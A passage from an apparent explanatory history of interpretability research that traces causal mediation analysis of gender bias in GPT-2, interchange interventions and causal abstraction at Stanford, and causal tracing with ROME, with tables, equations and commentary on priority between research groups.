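| Distilled | 0.118 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
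| Small | 0.249 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 0.774 | 115.9 | 3.5 |
| Large | 0.751 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| XL | 1.049 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

The random network shows almost no effect, so the bias comes from training. On Winobias the effect mostly grows with model size, but on the professions it does not follow size closely. The averages for professions depend heavily on jobs that people associate with women. In GPT-2 small, the mean effect was 129.4 for those jobs and 15.2 for jobs associated with men.

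### Sparse, synergistic and decomposable

The group described gender bias in these models as "sparse", meaning that few components account for most of the effect. They searched for a small set of heads that could reproduce the effect of all of them, adding at each step the head that most increased the indirect effect. In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144, and the first six selected came from layers 4 and 5. Among neurons, 4% were enough, and 57% of those were in the word embeddings or the first layer.

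These figures make the bias look somewhat more concentrated than it is. Many heads and neurons reduce the effect, so a search that picks only those that increase it can reach the total effect before finding all the components that matter. The strongest heads had recognizable functions. In the sentence about the nurse and the farmer, head 10 of layer 5 attended from "she" to the nurse, and head 6 of layer 4 attended to the farmer. Vig had already linked the first head to pronoun interpretation in 2019 using visualizations, so two quite different methods support that link.

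Components are "synergistic" if they have more effect together than separately. In GPT-2 small, replacing every neuron at the profession's position has an effect of 112.3, which equals the total effect by definition because nothing of "nurse" remains there. The neurons' separate effects add up to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons compound one another's effects.

Some of that gap probably comes from the measure. Since y is a ratio of two probabilities, contributions that add inside the model multiply in y. Two neurons that each raise y by half have separate effects of 0.5 and 0.5, but a joint effect of 1.5 × 1.5 − 1 = 1.25, even without any cooperation between them. On a single prompt, many tiny effects that sum to 4.0 would compound to about e⁴ − 1, or 54. Cooperation is a poor description of the attention heads in any case. Their joint effect differed from the sum of their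 separate effects by 0.7% to 11.3%, and the group described them as working mostly independently.

The remaining claim, that the bias is "decomposable", means that the total effect is roughly the direct effect plus the indirect effect. This held for the strongest heads one at a time and for all heads together. A linear model would guarantee it, but GPT-2 is not linear, so the result surprised the group. They proved that it follows if

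$$y_{\text{set-gender}}(u) - y_{\text{set-gender},\,z_{\text{null}}(u)}(u) = y_{\text{null},\,z_{\text{set-gender}}(u)}(u) - y_{\text{null}}(u).$$

Both sides give the effect of switching the head between its two values. On the left the model reads the edited sentence, and on the right it reads the original. The condition therefore holds when the head has the same effect in both contexts, which statisticians call "no interaction". The group divided both sides by the original y, plotted one against the other for every head and every Winobias example, and fitted a straight line. The line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, with an R² of 0.78. The two sides agree well on average, but with considerable scatter in individual cases.

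They later repeated the experiments on five other kinds of model. Transformer-XL and XLNet, which can predict text one word at a time like GPT-2, gave similar results for attention heads. BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa fill in masked words instead, so there is no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words. Their results depended on the scoring method, and the effects in BERT-large appeared sparse with one method but not with another. Among GPT-2's neurons, the effect was strong in the word embeddings and then dropped rapidly. None of the five other models showed this pattern, and the group had no compelling explanation for the difference.

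### When components interact

Six years later, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, examined what happens when the no-interaction condition fails. Let Y(i, j) be the output when the network runs on input i while one component takes its value from input j, and write b for the base input and s for the source input. They define the interaction as

$$\mathrm{INT} = \bigl[Y(s,s) - Y(s,b)\bigr] - \bigl[Y(b,s) - Y(b,b)\bigr].$$

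The first bracket is the effect of copying the component's base value into the source run, and the second is the effect of copying its source value into the base run.

The network that adds S and W has no interaction. With S = 4 and W = 5 on the base input and S = 9 and W = 6 on the source input, swapping S changes the output by 5 in either direction. If the network multiplied S and W instead, copying S into the base run would raise the output from 20 to 45, a change of 25, but the reverse swap would lower it from 54 to 24, a change of 30. The difference of 5 is the interaction, which arises because changing S has a larger effect when W is 6 than when it is 5. The total effect, 54 − 20 = 34, consists of an indirect effect of 25, a direct effect of 4 and the interaction of 5. Direct and indirect effects add up to the total only if the interaction is zero, which is the condition that Vig and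 colleagues needed.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that the natural indirect effect contains interaction, but they use that name for the first bracket, as some statisticians do. Vig's group followed Pearl and used the name for the second bracket, which the 2026 paper calls the "pure" indirect effect. Which effect counts as pure depends on which input is the baseline, but swapping the two inputs does not change the interaction.

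Transformers are prone to interaction because later layers apply nonlinear functions to the residual stream, where a replaced output mixes with everything that comes from the other input. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write Ψ for the function that the later layers compute from the stream, δ_M for the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and δ_B for the change in everything that bypasses it. The four outputs in the definition are the values of Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. Integrating along one side and then the other gives

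$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B,$$

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. The interaction is therefore small if the edit barely changes the component, if it barely changes the rest of the stream, or if the later layers respond almost linearly.

They attribute the 2020 result to how small the edit from "she" to "he" is. This is plausible, especially as GPT-2 reads from left to right, so every activation before the pronoun is identical in the two runs. Their own measurements only partly support it. They ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of each direction of swap and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.996 for sentences that differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural, but 0.603 for the gender bias task. A rank correlation gives the many heads with almost no effect as much weight as the few strong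 ones, and the 2026 experiments replaced the heads' outputs, not just their attention weights. The two results can therefore both be right, but a complete ranking of heads for gender bias depends on the direction of the swap.

Their main experiment used a task on which the interaction is large. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Researchers at Redwood and elsewhere had earlier traced this ability to 26 heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues generated 1,000 such prompts and paired each with one that had the same template but new names, none of them repeated. They patched all 144 heads in both directions and measured the change in the model's score for the correct name relative to the wrong one. The results for three heads show how different the two directions can be:

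| Head | Role | Gain from copying it into the prompt without a repeated name | Loss from replacing it in the normal prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the correct name to the output | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Pushes towards the wrong name | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

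Head 9 of layer 9 has the largest gain of all 144 heads but ranks only twelfth by loss, because its contribution shrinks when the rest of the model is also processing the normal prompt. The head in layer 5 has almost no effect alone, because other heads must be active to use its information about repetition. Nine heads detect repetition and pass on its position, and eight of them fall outside the top 26 when heads are ranked by gain. Ranking by loss places other heads too low. Four backup heads that resemble the name-copying heads rank between 4th and 12th by gain but between 15th and 128th by loss.

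Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the effect of replacing a group of components equals the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction for every pair and larger subset. Replacing all 144 heads at once lowered the score by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from replacing only the 26 heads. The gap between 4.0 and 112.3 in the gender bias experiment is a sum of such interactions. By its own ratio, the 2020 group therefore found very little interaction between a head and its surroundings and a great deal among neurons. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting interactions to show how components depend on one another, instead of trying to remove them.

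### Three versions and their sources

The gender bias paper has three versions, and only the first is evidence of what the group knew in April 2020. That preprint already contains the definitions, the nurse example and all three findings, but it studies only GPT-2 models.

The NeurIPS version focuses on sparsity. It no longer presents synergism as a finding and mentions decomposability only in a figure caption and a footnote. It adds an experiment in which "person" replaces the profession and the continuation is "they". The total effects were much smaller, between 7.5 and 9.6 in three GPT-2 models, and the neurons responsible were spread over more layers. Vig and colleagues reported these results separately because "they" may have been plural. They presented the paper on 8 December 2020, in a session on language and audio applications.

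In the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews, one reviewer asked the group to acknowledge that treating gender as binary could cause harm, and suggested testing other architectures. The experiment with "they" may respond to the first request. The expanded version of November 2020 adds other architectures, three alternative measures of bias, and citations of CausaLM and amnesic probing. It also restores the three findings.

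The same reviewer wanted the group to state the assumptions of mediation analysis, such as that nothing unmeasured influences both the mediator and the outcome, and suspected that residual connections might violate them. The April preprint had largely addressed this. Someone who can set an activation by hand and rerun the model doesn't need the assumptions that statisticians use to estimate effects from observed data. Residual connections do make the effects harder to interpret, but because they allow interactions.

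Vig and colleagues credited the concepts of direct and indirect effects to Pearl's 2001 paper and earlier work by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland. They called mediation analysis unexplored for deep language models and named one near precedent, a 2019 paper by Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie. That paper applied it to simpler models and data and did not measure natural indirect effects, the part of the analysis that requires a swap. Vig and colleagues also mentioned the LSTM experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, but as a guide to reducing bias in future work. They credited nobody with copying an activation from one run to another, which suggests that they took the swap directly from Pearl's definition.

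In the April preprint, they also suggested measuring effects along particular paths through a network as a promising next step, citing a 2005 paper by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl. Path patching, which does this for transformers, appeared two and a half years later.

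## Interchange interventions at Stanford, 2020 to 2021

Vig and colleagues posted their mediation preprint on 26 April 2020. They had measured how much of a bias passes through each part of GPT-2. On 30 April, Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts posted a preprint on interchange interventions. They asked whether a network that gives the right answers uses a particular algorithm to reach them.

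They came to this question from linguistics. Geiger's curriculum vitae lists degrees in symbolic systems and computer science, both finished at Stanford in June 2019, and a doctorate in linguistics begun that September. In 2019 Geiger, Potts and two others had published a paper on how to test fairly whether a network generalizes to new sentences. The April 2020 preprint explains that a network might pass such a test without having the internal structure the test was supposed to require, so the researchers looked for that structure directly.

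### Negation and word meaning

Their task was natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. "The children are holding tulips" entails "The children are holding flowers", because every tulip is a flower. If the two sentences are swapped, the correct label is neutral, since the flowers might be roses. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "The children are not holding flowers" entails "The children are not holding tulips", but not the other way round.

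The researchers built a dataset of 2,678 such examples and called it MoNLI, for Monotonicity NLI. In each example, the premise and hypothesis differ in one word, and one of the two words is broader in meaning than the other. Models trained on general-purpose NLI data failed systematically on the examples with "not". Further training on negated examples fixed this. The BERT model they chose for their interventions reached 94.5% on held-out negated examples and still scored 90.5% on SNLI, the large Stanford dataset they had first trained it on. Two other kinds of model also learned negation but lost accuracy on SNLI.

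BERT seems to have acquired most of the necessary word knowledge before it was trained on any NLI data. A copy with general language training but no SNLI training scored 98.5% on the negated test, while a copy with neither scored 62.3%.

To solve the task in general, the researchers thought, BERT must do something like the following algorithm, which they named INFER:

1. Find the relation between the two words that differ, and store it in a variable called *lexrel*.
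2. If the example contains "not", return the reverse of *lexrel*.
3. Otherwise, return *lexrel*.

The variable has two values, which we can call "narrower" and "broader", describing the premise's word relative to the hypothesis's word. If INFER returns "narrower", the label is entailment, and if it returns "broader", the label is neutral. A network could also get the right answers without this variable, for instance by learning separately what each pair of words implies with and without "not".

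### One swap between two examples

A researcher can change *lexrel* in INFER by typing in the other value, but nobody knows which 768 numbers would represent "broader" in BERT. Researchers can instead take the vector from an example in which the premise's word is broader. In the talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger distinguishes interchange interventions from steering a model or jittering its activations on the grounds that the former use a value that the network actually computes for some real input.

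The researchers guess where BERT stores *lexrel*, choosing one token position at one layer. They run BERT on the base example, replacing the vector at that location with the one from the source example. Then they run INFER on the base example with *lexrel* set to its value on the source example, and check whether BERT and INFER return the same label.

The base example pairs the premise "The children are holding tulips" with the hypothesis "The children are holding flowers". Here *lexrel* is "narrower" and the label is entailment. The source example pairs "She does not own an animal" with "She does not own a dog". Its *lexrel* is "broader", but "not" reverses the relation, so the label is also entailment. If we put "broader" into the base example, which has no "not" to reverse it, INFER returns neutral. BERT should therefore switch to neutral as well, although it answers entailment on both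 examples without intervention.

This case matters because other vectors could also affect the answer. A location might store whether the sentence contains "not", or it might store the finished label. The table gives the result of swapping each kind of vector from four different sources into the tulip example.

| Source premise and hypothesis | Label of source | Location stores *lexrel* | Location stores negation | Location stores the label | BERT does not use the location |
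|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She owns an animal / a dog | Neutral | Neutral | Entailment | Neutral | Entailment |
| She does not own a dog / an animal | Neutral | Entailment | Neutral | Neutral | Entailment |
| She does not own an animal / a dog | Entailment | Neutral | Neutral | Entailment | Entailment |
| She owns a dog / an animal | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |

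A location that stores *lexrel*, negation or the label changes BERT's answer in two of the four swaps. A researcher who recorded only the average size of the change could not tell these three locations apart. They differ in which swaps change the answer, and an interchange intervention tests this by comparing the result of each swap with INFER's prediction.

Vig and colleagues removed some of this ambiguity in another way. Their base and source sentences differed only in a word that indicates gender, so any effect had to come from that word. But a large indirect effect doesn't show whether a neuron carries the gender of the noun or, say, a preference for the pronoun "he". On the other hand, their method needs no algorithm to start from, so a researcher can use it to scan every neuron in a model. It also detects small effects that the Stanford test would miss, such as a drop in BERT's probability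 of entailment from 95% to 60%, which leaves the label unchanged.

### Looking for the variable in BERT

The researchers considered three token positions: the two words that differ, and a marker that BERT places at the start of every input and whose final vector the classifier reads. With twelve layers, this made 36 candidate locations. Trying every ordered pair of examples takes about 7 million swaps at a single location, and would have taken more than 250 million across all 36. They ran a random selection of swaps at each location, chose the most promising location, which was the third layer above the hypothesis's word, and ran all the swaps there.

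They didn't expect every swap to succeed, so they searched for subsets of MoNLI on which every swap did. They represented each example as a point in a graph and joined two points if swaps in both directions gave the label that INFER predicts. On the examples in a clique, a set of points that are all joined to one another, BERT responds to swaps exactly as it would if the chosen location stored *lexrel*.

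If all the examples in such a set have the same value of *lexrel*, INFER predicts that no swap will change the output, so even a location that BERT does not use would pass. The researchers therefore required each clique to contain at least one pair for which the swap changes the output. No efficient method is known for finding the largest clique in a graph, so they used an approximate one. They first discarded the examples with the fewest joined pairs for which the swap changes the output, then repeatedly discarded the example with the fewest joined pairs of any kind until a clique remained.

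They found separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. In the largest, all 9,506 swaps between different examples gave the predicted label. The four cliques together cover 245 examples, about 9% of MoNLI.

To judge whether cliques of this size could arise by luck, the researchers imagined a graph in which a coin toss decides whether each pair is joined. The expected number of cliques with k members is then

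$$\binom{2678}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2}.$$

This is about 10⁻¹¹ for k = 21 and falls rapidly for larger cliques. The preprint called the result "conclusive evidence" that BERT has a modular representation of word relations on these subsets.

That is too strong, because coin tosses are only one alternative. Examples with similar words probably respond to swaps in similar ways, which makes cliques more likely than the formula implies. When the researchers grouped word pairs that shared a word, the 98 examples in the largest clique came from only 13 of the 69 groups in MoNLI, whereas random sets of 98 consistently came from more than 30. In such a narrow set, some other property could have the same value as *lexrel* in every example, and the swaps could not distinguish the two.

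BERT may also follow INFER on more examples than the search found, because the researchers tested one vector at a time, assumed that BERT stores *lexrel* in the same place for every example, and used a search method that can miss larger cliques. By November 2020 they had softened their wording. In the preprint they asked whether BERT "implements" a modular representation. In the later text they asked whether it "mimics the causal dynamics" of INFER, and in the published title they claimed only that such models "partially embed" a theory of entailment and negation.

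The paper's clearest result is its comparison with probing. The researchers trained probes to predict *lexrel* from the vector above the hypothesis's word, and trained similar probes on random labels as a control. They also ran the full set of swaps at the eleventh layer, where the randomly selected swaps had looked unpromising.

| Layer | Probe accuracy for *lexrel* | Probe accuracy for random labels | Largest clique found |
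|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 72% | 98 examples |
| 11 | 100% | 71% | None |

The probe results are nearly the same, but at layer 11 the researchers found no subset of examples on which BERT follows INFER. This may be because by layer 11 BERT has already passed the information to the marker at the start, so the copy above the word no longer affects the answer.

### A theory and a harder task

The algorithm in the 2020 experiment had only one variable between input and output. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) set out a method for algorithms with any number of variables. They based it on the theory of causal abstraction, which Sander Beckers, Joseph Halpern and others had developed to define when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one.

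The version used at Stanford is called constructive abstraction. Suppose we have a simple model C and a network N. We assign each variable in C its own group of activations in N, with no activation in more than one group. C is a constructive abstraction of N if every intervention on a variable in C corresponds to an intervention on its group of activations in N, and the two always have corresponding effects. For interchange interventions on a variable V, this means that

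$$C^{V \leftarrow s}(b) = N^{L \leftarrow s}(b) \quad \text{for all inputs } b \text{ and } s,$$

where L is the location assigned to V, b the base input and s the source input. The left side is the simple model's output on b when V has the value it takes on s. The right side is the network's output on b after the swap at L. The equation must hold for each variable in turn. In the network that adds S and W, for example, a researcher has to test both hidden units.

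The definition allows C to be much simpler than N. Every neuron in one layer of N may connect to every neuron in the next, while C has only a few connections. A location in N may also contain information that its variable in C lacks, as long as the network doesn't use that information from that location. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) later extended the theory to a wider class of interventions.

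For their experiment, Geiger, Lu and their co-authors returned to Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI), a dataset from the 2019 paper. Its sentences combine quantifiers, adjectives, adverbs and negation. For example, the hypothesis "no angry baker eats no bread" contradicts the premise "every baker eats no bread". A rule-based algorithm computes the correct labels by comparing matching words in the two sentences, then combining the results into relations between noun phrases, verb phrases and finally whole sentences.

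In the hardest version of MQNLI, the training examples contain the minimum that a simple symbolic program would need to solve the test perfectly. The researchers trained BERT and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads sentences in both directions. Both learned the training examples almost perfectly, but on the test BERT scored 88.5% and the BiLSTM 46.3%. The best model in the 2019 paper, whose architecture followed the tree structure of each sentence, had scored 80.2%.

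To find out whether BERT had learned something like the bottom-up algorithm, the researchers tested one of the algorithm's steps at a time. For the object noun phrase, the variable is a relation such as the one between "stale bread" and "bread". They sampled 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and ran the swaps for all one million ordered pairs at each location they considered. They then looked for the largest clique containing at least one pair for which the algorithm predicts a changed label.

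For almost every step they found sizeable cliques in BERT and much smaller ones in the BiLSTM. The best location for the object noun phrase was in BERT's fourth layer, above the premise's adjective. Probes could detect the same relation at nearly all the locations tested, but the swaps succeeded at only a few.

The researchers had trained both networks to predict the relation between every pair of matching phrases as well as between whole sentences, so it is unsurprising that BERT computes these relations. The swaps showed that BERT also uses them to reach its final answer, at least on some examples. The BiLSTM's weaker results suggest that the training did not guarantee this. Because the researchers tested each step separately, the experiment does not show whether the whole tree of steps would pass at once. They concluded that BERT "partially realizes" the algorithm's structure.

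### Interchange intervention accuracy

The size of a clique is a poor summary of how well a hypothesis fits overall. In the coin-toss graph half of all pairs are joined, yet a clique of more than 20 examples almost never occurs. The group later adopted a simpler measure, interchange intervention accuracy, which the Stanford AI Lab describes as its primary metric of this kind. It is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts:

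$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbf{1}\!\left[N^{L \leftarrow s}(b) = C^{V \leftarrow s}(b)\right].$$

P is the set of pairs tested, and the term in the sum is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

The score depends heavily on which pairs P contains. In the table of swaps into the tulip example, a location that stores *lexrel* scores 100%. Locations that store negation or the label each score 50%, but so does a location that BERT doesn't use, because INFER predicts no change for two of the four sources. If we keep only the two sources for which it predicts a change, the unused location drops to 0%, and the locations for negation and the label stay at 50%. Geiger and colleagues applied this restriction in 2021 when they reported the success rates of individual locations.

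A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and still score below 100% on this measure. The Stanford AI Lab cites cases from a 2022 paper by Geiger and others, and says these networks found a good solution other than the proposed algorithm. A low score can also mean that the researcher tested the wrong location. The number of possible locations is astronomical because a location can be part of a vector or a combination of several vectors, so the group used probes and other methods to choose likely candidates.

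### Whether the theory came first

In 2022, the Stanford AI Lab described the 2020 experiment as "an early version of causal abstraction analysis". That is a fair description of the method, but the theory of causal abstraction does not seem to have inspired the experiment. The first version of the preprint cites neither the work of Beckers and Halpern nor a 2016 paper by Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues, both of which the 2021 paper names as foundations.

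The preprint instead cites two 1996 articles, by David Chalmers and B. J. Copeland, on what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. It says that a network implements an algorithm if the same "what if" statements are true of the network's vectors and the algorithm's variables. For *lexrel*, this condition is the same equation that the 2021 paper uses for constructive abstraction. The group therefore most likely came up with the experiment first and recognized afterwards that an existing theory covered it.

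The link may have been Thomas Icard, a Stanford philosopher who works on causality. The preprint cites a 2017 work by Icard and thanks him and Hanson Lu for discussions, and both became co-authors in 2021. Icard may already have mentioned causal abstraction in those discussions, but the preprint cites no work on it.

### The four days between the preprints

Geiger, Richardson and Potts could not have developed their experiment after reading the mediation preprint, because their paper appeared only four days later. In that time, they would have had to create MoNLI, train several models on it, run two complete sets of about 7 million swaps and write the paper. The dates don't rule out earlier contact.

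A conference deadline may explain why the two groups posted their preprints within days of each other. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) did not allow authors to post a preprint under their names during an "anonymity period" before and during review. According to ACL's *CALL FOR PAPERS* for EMNLP 2020, a leading conference on language processing, that period began on 1 May, so anyone who planned to submit and wanted a public preprint had to post it by the end of April. An earlier timetable, in ACL's *REVISED CALL FOR PAPERS*, had set the date at 11 April. However, neither preprint mentions the deadline, and Vig and colleagues eventually published at NeurIPS. The Stanford paper appeared in November at BlackboxNLP, the workshop where both groups had found earlier work on interventions.

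The acknowledgements show no contact between the two groups. The Stanford preprint thanks Icard, Lu, Andrew Jong and John Hewitt, whose work on probes both groups cite, but nobody from the mediation group. Vig and colleagues thank only their funders. The Stanford preprint introduces the swap without crediting any earlier work for it. The version published in November 2020 cites Vig and colleagues as earlier intervention work, so the Stanford group knew of the mediation paper by then.

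In 2021 Geiger and colleagues named the mediation paper by Vig and colleagues, amnesic probing and their own new paper as the only works they knew of that had built a general method on interventions inside a model. They listed their 2020 paper among the "task-specific" ones but attributed the interchange intervention to it. Although that claim serves their interest, it is more credible because they had just credited Vig and colleagues with a more general method than their own earlier one.

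The two experiments also differ in almost every design choice that one group might have copied from the other. The Stanford group replaced whole vectors instead of single neurons or attention weights, swapped them between unrelated sentences, and checked the resulting label against an algorithm instead of measuring a ratio of probabilities.

The most obvious common source is Pearl's 2001 paper, from which the mediation group took its definitions. Geiger, Richardson and Potts cite it only for the general point that causal claims are about what would happen if something were different, and they never calculate an indirect effect. They swapped activations because they needed to give *lexrel* another value without knowing how BERT encodes it. They therefore most likely came up with using a swap to test a named variable independently. Separate invention is also more likely than a common source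 for the basic idea of copying an activation between runs, but this is less certain because both groups had read Pearl.

Neither group appears to have published an account of what it knew in April 2020. The Stanford AI Lab calls mediation analysis "early and influential" but does not say when its researchers first heard of it. It is unknown when each group first thought of the swap, whether anyone at Stanford had heard about the mediation work before the preprint appeared, and when between April and November the Stanford authors read it.

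## From mediation analysis to causal tracing, 2021 to 2022

While the Stanford group was building a theory around interchange interventions, members of the mediation group applied their method to grammar. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) studied how transformers choose a verb form that matches the subject. Three of the six authors, Gehrmann, Shieber and Belinkov, had written the gender bias paper with Vig, and the group said it was following that paper's approach. Belinkov then joined the project that produced causal tracing in February 2022.

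### Grammar instead of gender

Finlayson's group generated 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. The simplest prompts are like "The athlete", which should continue with "confuses" rather than "confuse". Other structures separate the subject from the verb with one or two adverbs, or with a phrase containing a second noun, as in "The mother behind the cars approves". The experiment changed the subject's number, replacing "athlete" with "athletes", whereas Vig and colleagues had replaced "nurse" with "man".

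The outcome y was again a ratio of two probabilities, this time the wrong verb form's over the right one's. Changing the subject's number makes the wrong form right, so the total effect for a prompt simplifies to

$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{1}{y_{\text{sg}}\; y_{\text{pl}}} - 1,$$

where the two ratios belong to the singular and plural versions of the prompt. If a model prefers the right form by 30 to 1 after "athlete" and by 50 to 1 after "athletes", the total effect is 30 × 50 − 1 = 1,499.

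When the verb directly followed the subject, the average effect in GPT-2 was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the size of the model, though larger versions did not consistently show larger effects. The effects for gender bias had stayed below 250. This gap is unsurprising, since GPT-2's training directly rewards grammatical predictions. Adverbs before the verb increased the effect, and phrases containing another noun reduced it.

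Finlayson and colleagues computed the natural indirect effect of each neuron and compared the strongest 5% in every layer. Their main result was that the effects kept growing towards the last layers when subject and verb were adjacent, but not when even one word separated them. In that case, the effects peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. They concluded that GPT-2 uses two mechanisms for agreement, one of which operates only when the two words are adjacent. Transformer-XL behaved like GPT-2, while XLNet showed a single pattern for all structures.

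Part of this difference may reflect how GPT-2 works. It predicts the verb from the activations at the position just before it. If the subject is at that position, a neuron there can affect the prediction even in the last layer. If another word intervenes, attention has to carry the information forward, which cannot happen after the last layer. Assuming that the researchers replaced neurons at the subject, as Vig and colleagues had done at the profession, the drop to zero was inevitable. The architecture does not guarantee the peak in the upper-middle layers or their finding that similar sentence structures depend on similar sets of neurons.

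### Three runs of one sentence

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, wanted to find out where a language model stores facts. Kevin Meng and Alex Andonian were at MIT, David Bau, the first author of *GAN Dissection*, at Northeastern University, and Belinkov at the Technion. They called their method causal tracing. It takes a prompt that the model completes correctly and runs it three times. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give the probabilities for one such prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of":

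1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher stores all its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, the vectors that represent its tokens before the first layer. The tokens here are "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
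3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but overwrites one activation, for instance the residual stream at "le" after layer 15, with its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

If we write p for the probability of the correct answer and h for the restored activation, the total effect and the indirect effect are

$$\mathrm{TE} = p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \mathrm{IE}(h) = p_{\text{corrupted},\; h \leftarrow \text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

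The total effect for the Space Needle prompt is 0.922. Suppose that restoring the state at "le" raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.401. The indirect effect would be 0.400, so restoring that single vector would recover about 43% of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of the states that carry the fact.

### Where the facts appeared to be

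The researchers traced 1,000 factual prompts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They used only prompts that the model had completed correctly, and repeated each trace with ten samples of noise. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.5 percentage points.

Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer did almost nothing, so the researchers restored ten neighbouring layers at once to separate the effects of the two kinds of layer. The table shows where restoration worked best on average.

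| Restored activations | Token | Layer | Probability of correct answer | Average indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | Last of the subject | About 15 | 15.0% | 6.5 |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last of the subject | Centred on 17 | 15.0% | 6.5 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last of the prompt | Centred on 32 | 16.5% | 8.0 |

The residual stream also has a large effect at the end of the prompt. Restoring the last vector there necessarily brings back the original answer completely, because the model reads its answer from that vector. The researchers were more interested in the site at the end of the subject's name, several words before the model has to answer. When they picked the best layer for each prompt separately, restoring the stream at that token raised the probability to 19.5%. This figure is higher partly because they chose the best of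 many layers after seeing the effects.

To find out what the MLP layers do at the last subject token, they restored the residual stream there but held that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer now had much less effect, but restoring a high layer still worked. The low layers therefore seem to supply the input to the middle MLPs, and the high layers seem to carry their output. Like path patching, this experiment blocks some routes through the network and leaves others open.

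From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of the subject's name. They proposed that attention in later layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They found similar traces in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers.

In some prompts, the decisive token was the first word of the name rather than the last. It was "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows" in "Windows Media Player". The first word may already have been enough to identify the company.

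### What causal tracing took from mediation analysis

Causal tracing measures the same indirect effect that Vig and colleagues measured, with the corrupted prompt as the untreated input and the removal of the noise as the treatment. The calculations differ only in that causal tracing subtracts the two probabilities, whereas the gender bias experiment calculated a proportional change in a ratio.

The researchers called the result of a restoration an "indirect effect" and cited both Pearl and the gender bias paper for the term. They credited Vig and colleagues with introducing causal mediation to find neurons responsible for gender bias, described CausaLM and amnesic probing, and presented causal tracing as "extending these ideas". Its advance, they wrote, was to measure the positive effects of hidden variables rather than only negative ones. This is a fair contrast with amnesic probing, which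 only deletes information. It fits the gender bias paper less well, because copying a neuron's value from "man" into the run on "nurse" already showed what the neuron could produce.

Several parts of the method were new to this line of work:

- The noise made it unnecessary to write a second, matching sentence for each prompt, which Feder and colleagues had considered the main obstacle to swaps.
- Vig and colleagues had replaced neurons and attention weights, while causal tracing restored whole vectors at every token and layer.
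- The windows of ten layers could reveal effects that no single layer had.
- The researchers used the traces to decide which weights to edit.

The opening example in the February preprint uses a different subject instead of noise. It copies vectors from a sentence about the soccer player Megan Rapinoe into one about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, which changes the model's answer for O'Neal's sport from basketball to soccer. This is ordinary activation patching between two inputs. The researchers described substituting another subject and adding noise as two ways to make the same change, but used noise for their averages.

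The February preprint cites neither of the Stanford papers on interchange interventions, although both had been public for months. On the project page for the version published at NeurIPS later that year, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues annotate the research they built on, but they don't mention the Stanford work there either. This doesn't show that they hadn't heard of it, since the preprint also omits the grammar paper by Finlayson's group, which Belinkov had co-written.

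The researchers derived causal tracing directly from mediation analysis and added the noise themselves. One of them had helped develop mediation analysis, and the group used its central quantity under the same name and credited the source. They did not need interchange interventions to arrive at causal tracing, and they had no proposed algorithm to compare with the network, as an interchange intervention requires.

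### From tracing to editing

If the middle MLP layers store facts, changing their weights should change the facts. The editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, has a different ancestor, a 2020 paper by Bau and others on rewriting image generators. It treats the second matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory. The layer's neurons form a vector k, the key, which represents a subject, and multiplying it by W produces a vector v, the value, which contains what the layer recalls about that subject. To insert a new pair k\* and v\*, ROME looks for the matrix that satisfies Ŵk\* = v\* and otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible. With K as the matrix of existing keys and C = KKᵀ, the solution is

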